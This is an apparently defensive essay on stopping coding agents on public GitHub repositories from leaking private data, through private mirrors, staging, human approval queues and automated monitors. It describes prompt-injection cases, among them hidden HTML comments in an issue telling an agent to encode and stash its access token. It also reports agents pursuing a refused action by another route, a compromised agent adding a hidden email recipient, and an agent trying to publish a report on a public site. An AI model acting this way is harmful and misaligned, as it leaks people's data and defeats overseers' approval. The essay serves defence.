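A more basic problem with staging on a public repository is that any signed-in user could download the agent's output before the automated check begins. The file of requests is stored as an artifact, and GitHub's *Artifacts* lists the agent's proposed outputs and execution logs among the contents. Under GitHub's download rules, these would be available as soon as the agent's job uploads them. This is inferred from GitHub's documentation, not from a test.

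GitHub's diagram of the system shows a step that removes secrets before the threat check, so known tokens would probably be missing from the file, but a customer's name would still be there. The logs could reveal more than the proposed comment if they include private files that the agent read but did not quote.

Suppose an agent answers questions about the spreadsheet library and also has access to the company's support chats. At 10:40 it finishes a reply that names a customer, and its job uploads an artifact containing the request to post it. The automated check finds nothing wrong. At 13:00 the designated reviewer reads the reply, sees the name and refuses to post it. The reply never appears in the issue, but anyone with a GitHub account could have downloaded its text since 10:40. Unless the team has changed the retention period, the artifact stays available for about three months.

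This has the same ordering problem as merge review, although it exposes the text less than an ordinary comment would. GitHub doesn't email the artifact to people who follow the project, and a casual visitor to the issue won't see it. The text is therefore probably copied much less often, and an unnoticed file may well expire before anyone opens it. But a team that pays for a reviewer's time would reasonably expect refused text to stay private.

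GitHub's specification requires the agent's requests to pass between jobs as artifacts, partly because artifact storage comes with access control. That control keeps strangers out only if the repository is private, because any GitHub user can read the artifacts in a public one.

One option for human review has a similar flaw. Agentic Workflows blocks changes to certain sensitive files, such as lists of a project's dependencies, but a team can instead have a person review these changes before the agent opens a pull request. According to GitHub, the system then pushes the branch and creates an issue asking for a review. On a public repository, anyone can see both before the review takes place.

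A team can fix most of this by running the workflow in a separate private repository and letting it post to the public one. GitHub supports this arrangement, and the artifacts and logs then belong to the private repository. Setup takes more work because the team has to supply a token that can write to the public project and explicitly allow posts to it. New issues in the public project also don't automatically start a workflow in the private repository, so the team has to forward them or run the agent on a schedule.

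### Preview mode

Agentic Workflows also has a preview mode, called staged mode, in which the agent does its work but the system skips every write. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the run summary shows what the agent would have posted, including the full text of an issue or comment and the description and changes for a new pull request. A team can preview only some kinds of output, such as pull requests, while comments go out as usual.

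GitHub designed this preview feature for testing workflows, not for approving drafts. It recommends running the workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions, and repeating until the output looks right, then turning the preview off. GitHub describes no way to approve a preview and post that exact text. The next run produces new output, which may contain private material that was not in the preview.

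GitHub's specification nevertheless counts preview mode among its protections against prompt injection, because a person can look at the output first. That is true only while the mode is on. Once the mode is turned off, the workflow posts without a preview, even if an attacker has since planted an instruction.

A team could leave the mode on permanently and copy approved text into GitHub by hand. This would work for short comments, but some previews leave out what a reviewer needs to see. For file uploads, the preview shows only names and sizes, so a reviewer couldn't tell that a screenshot contained billing records. For a push to an existing pull request, it shows a summary of the patch.

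The preview can also leak. It appears on the run's summary page, which outsiders can open if the repository is public. If Noma's workflow had been in preview mode, the private file's contents would have appeared in that summary instead of in a comment. A team that wants to use previews to catch leaks should run them in a private repository.

### What each task loses

Keeping output private until someone has read it takes time and stops some tasks from working. GitHub argues in its specification that manual approval "creates bottlenecks" and defeats the purpose of automation, but it gives no measurements and puts performance benchmarks out of scope. Isbarov and colleagues counted how many useful tasks agents could still complete under several defences, but none of the defences held finished output for a person to read. The delays and failures below are therefore estimates based on how the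 tasks work.

Code changes lose the least from being kept as unposted drafts, because a developer can read, test and apply a patch on a private machine. Somebody is supposed to read the change before the merge anyway, so if that person reads it before publication instead, much of the delay just happens earlier. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, Copilot's pull requests typically stayed open for 13 hours, so an hour's wait beforehand would add little even if it saved no time later.

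Keeping a patch private prevents outside contributors from commenting on it, and in some projects they know the code best. Each correction also has to stay private until someone has checked it, so the agent cannot respond to a maintainer's comments by pushing a new version to the pull request, as it usually would. If other people change the same files while the patch waits, it may no longer apply.

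In GitHub's announcement, May Walter of the software company Hud.io says that "getting an agent to open a pull request was never the hard part" and that the difficulty is trusting it enough to merge. She is probably right about code quality, but to keep private data out of a public project, the team needs to trust the agent, or check its work, before it opens the pull request.

Issue triage, the sorting and labelling of new reports, is a poor fit for drafts. Checking a suggested label takes a maintainer almost as long as choosing one, so holding labels for approval removes most of the benefit. It also adds little protection if the team restricts the agent to a fixed list such as "bug" and "documentation", because those labels can't contain a customer's name. A sensible compromise is to post labels immediately and hold any comment that explains them.

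Triage exposes the agent to text written by strangers. In public repositories, GitHub Agentic Workflows by default shows agents only material from the project's owners, members and collaborators, so a workflow that sorts everyone's issues has to turn this filter off. A team that does so should be especially careful about letting that agent write free text.

**Replies to contributors** lose the most among the tasks that can still work as drafts. Much of a reply's value is its speed, and a draft has to wait for a maintainer, while an automated reply would appear as soon as the checks finished. The contributor may also add information during the wait, which makes the draft out of date. The maintainer still saves the time needed to find and write the answer, but the agent now only suggests replies instead of posting them automatically.

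These replies are also where a draft is most useful for preventing leaks. They are free text, often answer a stranger's question, and were how the private file leaked in GitLost. A project that cannot have someone read each reply could instead give the answering agent access only to public material and post its replies immediately.

How much the wait matters depends on who is waiting. *Repo Assist* (Syme, 2026) describes an assistant built on Agentic Workflows that labels issues, answers questions and proposes fixes for maintainers who have fallen behind. GitHub imagines a maintainer who arrives in the morning to find documentation updated, failed tests investigated and new pull requests ready. A private folder of patches would serve that maintainer almost as well, since they weren't going to read the work overnight. But a user in another time zone who asked a question the previous evening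 would notice the delay.

**Test runs that need a pushed branch** do not work with an unposted draft. An agent can run many tests in its own environment, which would be enough for the spreadsheet crash. But a project's automated workflows may test each change on several operating systems, and they normally start when someone pushes code or opens a pull request. GitHub does not support macOS machines for Agentic Workflows, so an agent running in one could not directly test a fix for a crash that happens only on a Mac.

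Teams that use Agentic Workflows may lose less than this suggests, because the pull requests it posts don't start the project's automated tests unless the team configures that separately. But if a project depends on those tests, a reviewer who has only a patch must either approve the code without them or publish the branch to run them. Running the tests before publishing requires a private place where the agent can push.

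## Working in a private copy of the repository

A private mirror is a team's non-public copy of a public repository. In the mirror, an agent can push branches, run the project's tests, open pull requests and reply to reviewers without outsiders being able to read any of it. The team then exports the changes it wants to publish by copying them to a public repository.

The review itself hardly changes, but it now takes place before outsiders can see the change.

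### From the copy to the export

A typical change goes through five steps:

1. A developer creates an empty private repository and copies the public project into it.
2. The agent pushes its commits to the mirror and opens a pull request there.
3. A reviewer reads the change, asks for corrections and merges it in the mirror.
4. A person or a program exports the approved change.
5. If the public project requires its own review, a developer opens a second pull request there.

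Nothing should become public before the export, but private material can escape during it or bypass it.

| What can escape | How it happens | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent adds a customer's spreadsheet as test data | Export only files that a person has checked |
| History | The agent deletes the spreadsheet later, but the export includes both commits | Combine the approved changes into one new commit |
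| Commit messages | A message names a customer or links to a private discussion | Write a new message for the public commit |
| Author details | The commits include an employee's work email address | Choose a public name and address before exporting |
| Attachments | Someone copies a screenshot from the private pull request into the public one | Open and check each attachment first |
| Anything the agent can read | The agent's token also works on public repositories | Give the agent a token that works only for the mirror |

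The agent's access token matters most, because an agent that can write to the public repository can skip the export. If the agent uses its developer's own GitHub account, only its instructions confine it to the private copy.

### GitHub's app for private mirrors

GitHub (2024) released a beta version of its Private Mirrors App for companies that want to review their open-source contributions privately. GitHub explained that it could not offer this as a built-in feature because of the way forks are connected. The app creates a public fork of the outside project and a private mirror of that fork. Once a change has passed review in the mirror, the app copies it to the public fork, and a developer opens an ordinary pull request from there.

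Outsiders can read the change as soon as it reaches the fork, before anyone opens the public pull request. The search for private material therefore has to finish in the mirror. The app helps by setting up rules that can require particular teams to approve the mirror's pull requests.

The app does not rewrite commits, so the history, authors' names and signatures survive the export, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub Private Mirrors App*, which reproduces the app's introduction. This gives people credit, but it would also publish a file that an agent added and later deleted. GitHub suggests removing such files and then using a squash merge, which combines a branch's commits into one.

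The app also supports employer-managed GitHub accounts, which ordinarily cannot interact with public repositories. An agent that has only a managed account should therefore be unable to post on a public repository, even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to do so.

Companies must host the app themselves, and GitHub's support contracts do not cover it. Ecosyste.ms still lists it as a beta. GitHub's announcement includes no figures on leaks reviewers have caught with it, so the case for the app is based on the order of its steps rather than on measured results.

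### Filtering the export with Copybara

A team that runs its own public project can automate the export with Copybara, a tool that Google uses internally to move code between repositories. According to Bazel Central Registry's *Copybara* (2025), a common use is to keep a confidential repository and a public one in sync. The team writes a configuration file specifying which files to copy and what to change, such as folder names or text.

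Copybara applies these rules to every export, so nobody has to remember to leave out an internal folder. But whoever writes the rules can't anticipate everything an agent might add. If the rules allow the whole tests folder, Copybara will also export a customer's spreadsheet that an agent put there.

Commit messages and author details also need rules. The example configuration in Copybara's introduction copies the original authors' details to the destination. A configuration file that Google published for one of its projects loads functions that scrub code, documents and commit messages. Under its instructions, the developer first does a dry run, then turns the result into a patch and tests it. A team could have its reviewer read that patch, because it shows what the export will contain. A reviewer who reads only the private pull request could miss a name that the scrubbing rules failed to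 remove.

In *metadata.squash_notes _with_ metadata.map_references?*, sudoforge (2022) pointed out that a reference such as "#34" in a commit message links to the wrong issue once Copybara has moved the message to another repository. sudoforge wanted to add the original repository's name to each reference. In an export from a private mirror, that would publish the mirror's name, so deleting the reference is safer.

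A service can run Copybara automatically. If the service exports each change as soon as someone merges it in the mirror, the merge review is the last human check before publication, so the reviewer has to look for private data as well as bugs.

### Forks as staging areas

A fork would be easier to keep up to date than a separate mirror, but a fork of a public repository cannot be private. Deleting the fork after the review does not solve the problem, since the fork's commits can remain accessible through related repositories, as GitHub warns.

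In *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, Leon reports finding 40 working API keys in deleted forks of three repositories belonging to a large AI company. Outsiders can open a commit from a deleted fork if they have its identifier, and GitHub accepts shortened identifiers with as few as four characters. There are only 65,536 four-character identifiers, so a program can try them all.

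A private fork of a private repository carries a different risk, which arises when the original becomes public. Suppose a company plans to publish a tool and keeps an internal version with extra features in a private fork. When the company makes the original repository public, GitHub keeps the fork private and separates the two. Leon found that outsiders could still read commits made in the fork before the original became public, but not later ones. A mirror that was never a fork avoids this problem.

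### Temporary private forks for security fixes

Forks of public repositories on GitHub are public, with one exception. GitHub's *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability* describes a private fork where maintainers can fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Someone first writes a draft security advisory, a private description of the flaw, and then creates the fork from it. People with access push changes and open pull requests in the fork, and an administrator merges all the pull requests into the public project at once.

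According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, each pull request from the private fork is merged as a single commit titled "Merge commit from fork", so an agent's earlier attempts do not become public. Publishing the advisory then deletes the fork and all its review comments. A private fork suits an agent that finds security flaws in public code, since its fix can stay private until the merge.

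Some people outside the organisation can still open the fork. Canonical's *How to apply security patches without the risk of exposing vulnerabilities* explains that when a maintainer accepts a report of a flaw, GitHub automatically makes the reporter a collaborator on the advisory. Collaborators can open the fork, so if an agent working there copies a customer's file into a test, the reporter may be able to read it straight away.

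GitHub also doesn't enforce the public branch's protection rules at the merge, so a project cannot rely on its usual requirement for a second approval. GitHub's *Security advisory permissions are now generally available* (2026) announced in November that organisations on some plans can let more people create these forks, but merging from them still requires a repository administrator or security manager. A developer can therefore run an agent in the fork while someone else decides when to publish its work.

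Temporary private forks are a poor substitute for a general mirror because they are created from security advisories, which ordinary bug fixes have no reason to have. Automated tests and other integrations also can't access these forks. Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub's workflow system, so it probably can't work in one, but an agent on a developer's machine could push to one with the developer's credentials.

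Users complain most about the missing tests. In a discussion started by GitHub, one maintainer said the lack of tests keeps their project from using the forks, and another said they mostly use separate private repositories instead. GitHub acknowledges in its plans that a project may release an untested fix, find a bug in it and then have to release a second fix. Testing by hand also takes more time as reports increase. Alpha-Omega reports that a vulnerability programme for JavaScript projects went from three published flaws last year to almost 150 so far this year.

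GitHub is working on support for running tests but has given no date. It explains that details of a flaw could leak through automatic messages to other services, through third-party apps, or through workflows that run untrusted code. An ordinary private mirror can run tests today, but it can leak in the same ways. For example, a team that connects its mirror to an outside testing service should check who can read that service's logs.

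### Posts that have to be public

An agent that answers questions in public issues or reviews outsiders' pull requests cannot do its whole job in a private mirror. It can draft its reply there, but someone has to post the reply publicly before the contributor can see it. The GitLost leak came from such a reply, so moving the project's code into a mirror would not have prevented it.

A check on exported code changes may not cover the text that accompanies them. Several banks use Git Proxy, a program that sits between developers and outside repositories and can hold a push until it passes the company's checks and approvals. CNCF's *RBC's open source voyage* (2025) describes it as central to the Canadian bank RBC's strategy for contributing to open source. But Git Proxy controls Git operations, which don't include writing a pull request's description. According to FINOS's *Git Proxy v2.0* (2026),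 the maintainers are exploring how to cover descriptions and comments in version 3. Without that coverage, an agent could send a clean commit through the proxy and still name a customer in the public pull request's description.

An agent can also publish from a private repository without using the export, as the agents in PixelLeak did. In the manufacturer's case, Glow reports that the agent ran on the employee's laptop and used the employee's personal GitHub account, so restrictions on the company's own repositories would not have stopped it. Running the agent on a separate machine, with credentials only for the mirror, would have blocked that route.

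### One fix by both routes

Suppose the spreadsheet library misreads dates, and a customer's file is the best example of the bug. The agent copies the file into the tests folder and fixes the bug. The table compares the two routes using invented times.

| Time | Working in the public repository | Working in a private mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | The agent pushes the fix and the customer's file, and outsiders can read both | The agent pushes the same commit to the mirror |
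| 13:00 | The reviewer notices the file and asks for made-up data | The reviewer notices the file and asks for made-up data |
| 13:15 | The agent replaces the file, but outsiders can still open the old commit | The agent replaces the file |
| 14:00 | The reviewer merges the fix | The reviewer merges the fix in the mirror, and a developer exports it as one new commit |
| 14:10 | | The developer opens a public pull request, and the tests run again |
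| 15:00 | | A second maintainer merges the fix |

The mirror prevents the leak because the reviewer notices the file, but it adds an hour, a second pull request and another round of tests. If he had missed the file, the mirror would only have delayed the leak from 10:12 to 14:00.

If the agent had used made-up data from the start, the extra hour would have had no benefit. So a team could use the mirror only for tasks where the agent can read private material.

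### What a second repository costs

While a change waits in the mirror, other people keep changing the public project. Someone has to bring their work into the mirror and resolve any conflicts. Copybara makes this more orderly by requiring the team to choose one repository as authoritative. Outsiders can still contribute to the other repository, and Copybara moves their changes across. According to Bazel Central Registry, the team then handles a conflict as it would any out-of-date change, so the team still has to resolve it.

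The team also has to maintain two sets of access rules, test settings and stored passwords, which can become inconsistent. A fix might pass in the mirror because a test there can reach an internal database, then fail in the public repository. Checks at the export also add delays. FINOS says pushing a very large repository through the first version of Git Proxy could take several minutes, and that the new version roughly halves the time. A few minutes hardly matter for one fix a day, but they could add up for a team whose agents push many small changes.

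A mirror also prevents outside feedback, as an unposted patch does, and the loss is harder to measure. If the private repository is the authoritative one, contributors may see completed commits but none of the discussion behind them. Many open-source projects expect to decide on changes in public, and volunteers may lose interest if they can't take part.

Exports can also remove credit. In *make copybara keep co-author when moving commits to public*, Moody asks colleagues at the database company MongoDB to preserve co-authors' names when Copybara publishes their commits. The request is still unresolved. Losing those names can hide an agent's part in the work.

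Some companies, though, would publish nothing without a mirror. GitHub built its app because fears about leaked credentials, personal data and intellectual property make it difficult or impossible for many companies' developers to contribute to open source. With a mirror, outsiders would see such a company's work late, but they could still use it.

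## Requiring a person to approve each post

An agent that answers strangers eventually has to post in public, so keeping its work in a private draft or mirror only postpones the decision whether to publish each reply. When each post requires approval, a person makes that decision after reading the agent's text while it is still private.

### Three decisions called approval

A team that says "a person approves everything" may mean any of three things.

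| What the person approves | What they can read when they decide | Can outsiders already read the agent's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the agent | The request and any text that strangers have added | No, because the agent has not written it yet |
| Posting the agent's text | The text itself | No |
| Merging the change | The change and the discussion around it | Yes |

Only approval of the post lets someone examine the agent's words before outsiders can.

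A project on GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each workflow run that an outsider's contribution would start. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that this approval "neither constrains the agent nor sanitizes the contribution".

A maintainer may still notice a planted instruction in the request, but can't foresee an accidental leak by reading it. A maintainer who reads an ordinary bug report can't tell from it that the agent will paste a customer's name into its answer.

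The pull request is already public before anyone clicks Copilot's "Approve and run workflows" button, so clicking it doesn't approve a post either. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define workflows, so they are looking for dangerous code rather than private text.

In March 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators skip this approval, though it remains on by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person "slows down the feedback loop" for finding out whether tests pass.

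### Building a check the agent can't skip

The simplest way to approve posts is to confirm each tool call, as Claude Desktop asks users to do by default. This suits a developer who is already at the keyboard. But the request to post a comment arrives among requests to read files and run tests, and can look much like them.

A team can instead collect proposed comments in a private queue, where a maintainer reads several together and edits, rejects or posts each one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a similar prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built for his agent's actions. The prototype sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. He shelved it when Anthropic released its own automatic checker.

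The third option is a protected job that holds the permission to post and pauses until a named reviewer approves. GitHub Agentic Workflows offers this, though the text must be stored privately while it awaits approval.

In all three designs, the agent must have no other way to post. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. A queue fails this test if the agent is also logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, because the agent can then post a comment without using the queue. The reviewer's side should hold the credential for posting, and the agent should have only read access.

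Withholding the posting credential also prevents an agent from getting around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who had refused several requests, watched the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. An agent without the credential can rewrite its comment any number of times, but the reviewer still has to approve each version before it is posted.

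### Showing the exact text and destination

If an approver reads only the agent's summary of a comment, the comment can contain something the approver never saw. Kodathala and colleagues showed this with an email. A user asked an agent to send a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to an attacker. The researchers gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the copy, and refused it when they saw the real list of recipients. The test involved no people, but a human approver who saw only that description would also have had nothing to object to.

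The destination of a public post includes the repository, the thread and whether outsiders can read them. A paragraph that is fine in a private pull request may be a leak in a public one.

#### Text that GitHub does not display

The approver also has to see the raw text. GitHub posts can contain HTML comments, which are notes that stay in the stored text but do not appear on the page. A program that fetches the text receives them. If the approver sees only a formatted preview, an agent could publish a customer's name in an HTML comment without the approver seeing it.

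Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. After they filtered out routine markers from GitHub apps, 3.4% still contained hidden text. Most of it was benign, such as instructions in a project's issue template. Hidden text is therefore too common to treat as a warning sign by itself, and an approval screen should simply show it.

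Agents write some of this hidden text themselves. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text meant for AI agents, and two thirds of them came from projects coordinating their own agents. For instance, an agent may leave a hidden note that it has claimed an issue, so that other agents skip it. This use grew fivefold in four months. A team that reviews only what appears on the page would miss any private information in these notes.

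The researchers found 47 hidden markers in ten projects stating that someone had approved something or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can write the same marker, so a team should keep its record of approvals somewhere outsiders cannot write to.

Hidden text also makes a person's approval of an agent's run less reliable. In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the repository for Google's Gemini CLI. On the page it looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys, but hidden text told the project's agent to encode its access token and store it under a name that suggested a list of duplicate issues. A maintainer who read the page and then started the agent would have approved a run without seeing those instructions.

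A reviewer who sees the raw text of a post could still mistake an encoded token for a harmless string of letters. A program is better at decoding strings, but a person is better at recognising a customer's name, so a team needs both.

Attacks like this are rare. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. None worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments, which is a simple precaution for any text an agent reads.

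#### Changes after approval

An outsider could also edit a comment or update a pull request's branch after a maintainer has looked at it but before the agent reads it, as Fendley and colleagues warned. To prevent this, a workflow can save the version that the maintainer saw and give the agent only that version.

The agent's comment should be posted exactly as the reviewer approved it. If the agent rewrites the comment after approval, the new version may contain something the reviewer never read. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight approval mechanisms from common agent frameworks, and four of them allowed the action to change after approval. Their own system saves the action, shows the approver a description generated from the saved copy, and carries out only that copy. It rejects any different action the agent submits afterward.

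For comments, this means posting the stored text and asking for approval again if the text or destination changes. Later edits to a comment also need approval. Links are harder because a comment can stay the same while the image or branch it links to changes. A reviewer should open what the comment links to, and the team should link to a fixed copy that the agent cannot replace.

### How often people catch a bad request

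Developers nearly always approve an agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic, which has published the most data on the subject. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These figures support Milanta and Beurer-Kellner's remark, made without numbers, that many users choose "Always Allow". An agent that can run shell commands without approval may be able to use them to post public comments on GitHub.

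A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 comments and ten of them contain private material. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the comments and prevents ten leaks, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100% and prevents none. A high rate does show that the reviewer rarely changes the outcome, so most of the time spent on approvals goes to harmless requests.

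To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once per session, it replaced an approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a maintainer protecting her own customers would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for anyone who has to approve an agent's comments all day.

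*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better prompt helps. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
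| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the relevant steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The exact details helped, but people who had them still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues explain this with an example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the approver can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

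A public comment can mislead a reviewer in the same way. A paragraph about how a program handles dates looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent copied it from a private repository. The approval screen should therefore list the private sources the agent has read next to the exact text of the comment.

Linking the steps may help further, but the study was so small that the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The results are also probably optimistic, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas a maintainer might see only one in several months and stop expecting them.

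Developers who review code carefully may not be as careful when approving an agent's posts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so a warning about leaks may not be enough to change the habit. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

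The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents working with files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the request. Some users turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds delivery pressure as a possible cause, and warns vendors against interpreting repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust.

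An agent can worsen reviewers' fatigue by asking for approval too often. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of approval requests in any of the seven frameworks where they could measure this. An attacker who controlled an agent could hide one harmful comment among dozens of dull ones, so the approval queue should have a cap.

This research all concerns commands and other agent actions, not how often people notice private data in a proposed GitHub comment. They may do better with comments, since most maintainers can read a paragraph more easily than a long shell command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This shows that people do reject text when they have a reason to read it, though many of them probably just wanted a different plan.

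### Reviewing 40 comments a day

Suppose an agent proposes 40 comments a day. At the median times that Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer would need about 11 minutes a day with the short description, 16 minutes with the exact details and 22 to 26 minutes with the fuller prompts. If the reviewer spent two minutes checking each comment's sources, the total would be 80 minutes.

Interruptions could take more time than the reading. If the requests arrive one at a time and the reviewer needs two minutes to get back to other work after each, that adds 80 minutes. Reading the queue twice a day avoids most of these interruptions but makes contributors wait. With sessions at 10:00 and 15:00, a reply the agent finishes at 15:30 stays in the queue until the next morning.

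Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would leak something. If one comment in 1,000 contains private material (an invented rate) and the agent writes 40 comments a day, the reviewer sees a leak on average every 25 working days, after about six and a half hours of reading at the pace for exact details. Volunteers with that prompt refused 57% of unsafe requests. A reviewer who catches the same share of leaks would read for roughly 11 hours for each one prevented. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it takes about 48 hours.

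Spending eleven hours on approvals is reasonable if it keeps a customer's medical details private, but it is a poor use of a volunteer's time if the agent can read only public code. Some teams evidently have little patience for approvals, since GitHub made even a one-click approval before test runs optional, although it gives no figures on how many projects have dropped it.

### Asking only about some posts

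A team can reduce the reviewing work by sending only the riskier posts to a person. The reviewer may also be more attentive with fewer requests to click through.

#### When the agent has read private data

The most promising rule is to require approval only if the agent has read something private. The team should not rely on the agent to report what it has read, because a manipulated agent could leave out the private material. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files and messages an agent reads and what it creates from them. If the agent writes a new file after reading several others, the monitor treats the new file as possibly containing material from all of them.

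In tests with two small models, the monitor detected 89% of 120 unsafe actions and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless ones. When the researchers let it block actions, the number of malicious runs in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. The monitor was less effective when it received only part of the record, detecting 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person and saying what information is missing, which seems a better use of a reviewer than asking for approval of every action.

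The cautious assumption about mixed sources can defeat the purpose. If an agent reads one private file in the morning and answers questions in the same session all day, every later comment needs approval. The team can avoid this by starting a new session for each task and giving most sessions access only to public material. Private details in the developer's own instructions must also count as private material.

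#### Only the first post in a thread

Requiring approval for only the first post in each thread is easier to build but much less safe. If the 40 comments fall in 15 threads, the reviewer reads only 15 comments. The first reply is often the least risky, such as a request for the version number. A stranger can then ask a follow-up question that leads the agent to a private file, and the agent posts its answer without review.

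Kodathala and colleagues' system asks for approval when an agent first contacts a new recipient. That makes sense for payments and email, where a familiar recipient is some reassurance. In a public thread, anyone can read the comments from the start, and the reviewer can't tell from the first comment what the second will contain. Anthropic's automatic checker has made a related mistake by treating the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

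#### Only posts that reach other people

Some companies separate messages to people from the rest of the agent's work. Vorwerck reports that the Nuro engineer lets Claude Code write code without asking him, but checks each pull request review himself before it goes out in his name. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured the automatic checker not to approve Slack messages or emails. Vorwerck's article is customer publicity from Anthropic and includes no figures on leaks. Still, under this arrangement the reviewer checks the messages, where a leak would occur, and does not have to approve requests to run tests.

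The same rule can cover code. Before a push or pull request runs, Anthropic's checker now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker stopped it and prompted the user for a decision. A rule based on the destination would help most with an agent that normally works in private, but it saves no review work for an agent whose whole job is to answer public questions.

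#### Letting a program decide what to ask about

A team could also let an automatic checker approve most posts and send the doubtful ones to a person. An early version of Anthropic's checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it would rarely interrupt anyone. It missed 5.7% of invented attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. An accidental leak is more like the real cases, because the agent is trying to help.

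That version also did not receive the output of Claude's tools, which Anthropic withheld so that planted text could not influence the checker. As a result, the checker could detect that Claude had opened a private file but could not recognise a sentence copied from it. Anthropic says the checker is not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

These rules work best together. Suppose 30 of the 40 daily comments come from sessions that can read only public material, and the agent posts them after an automatic scan. The other ten come from sessions with access to private files, and a person reads each one. At two minutes per comment, this review takes 20 minutes a day, slightly less than the 22 minutes needed to rush through all 40 at 33 seconds each.
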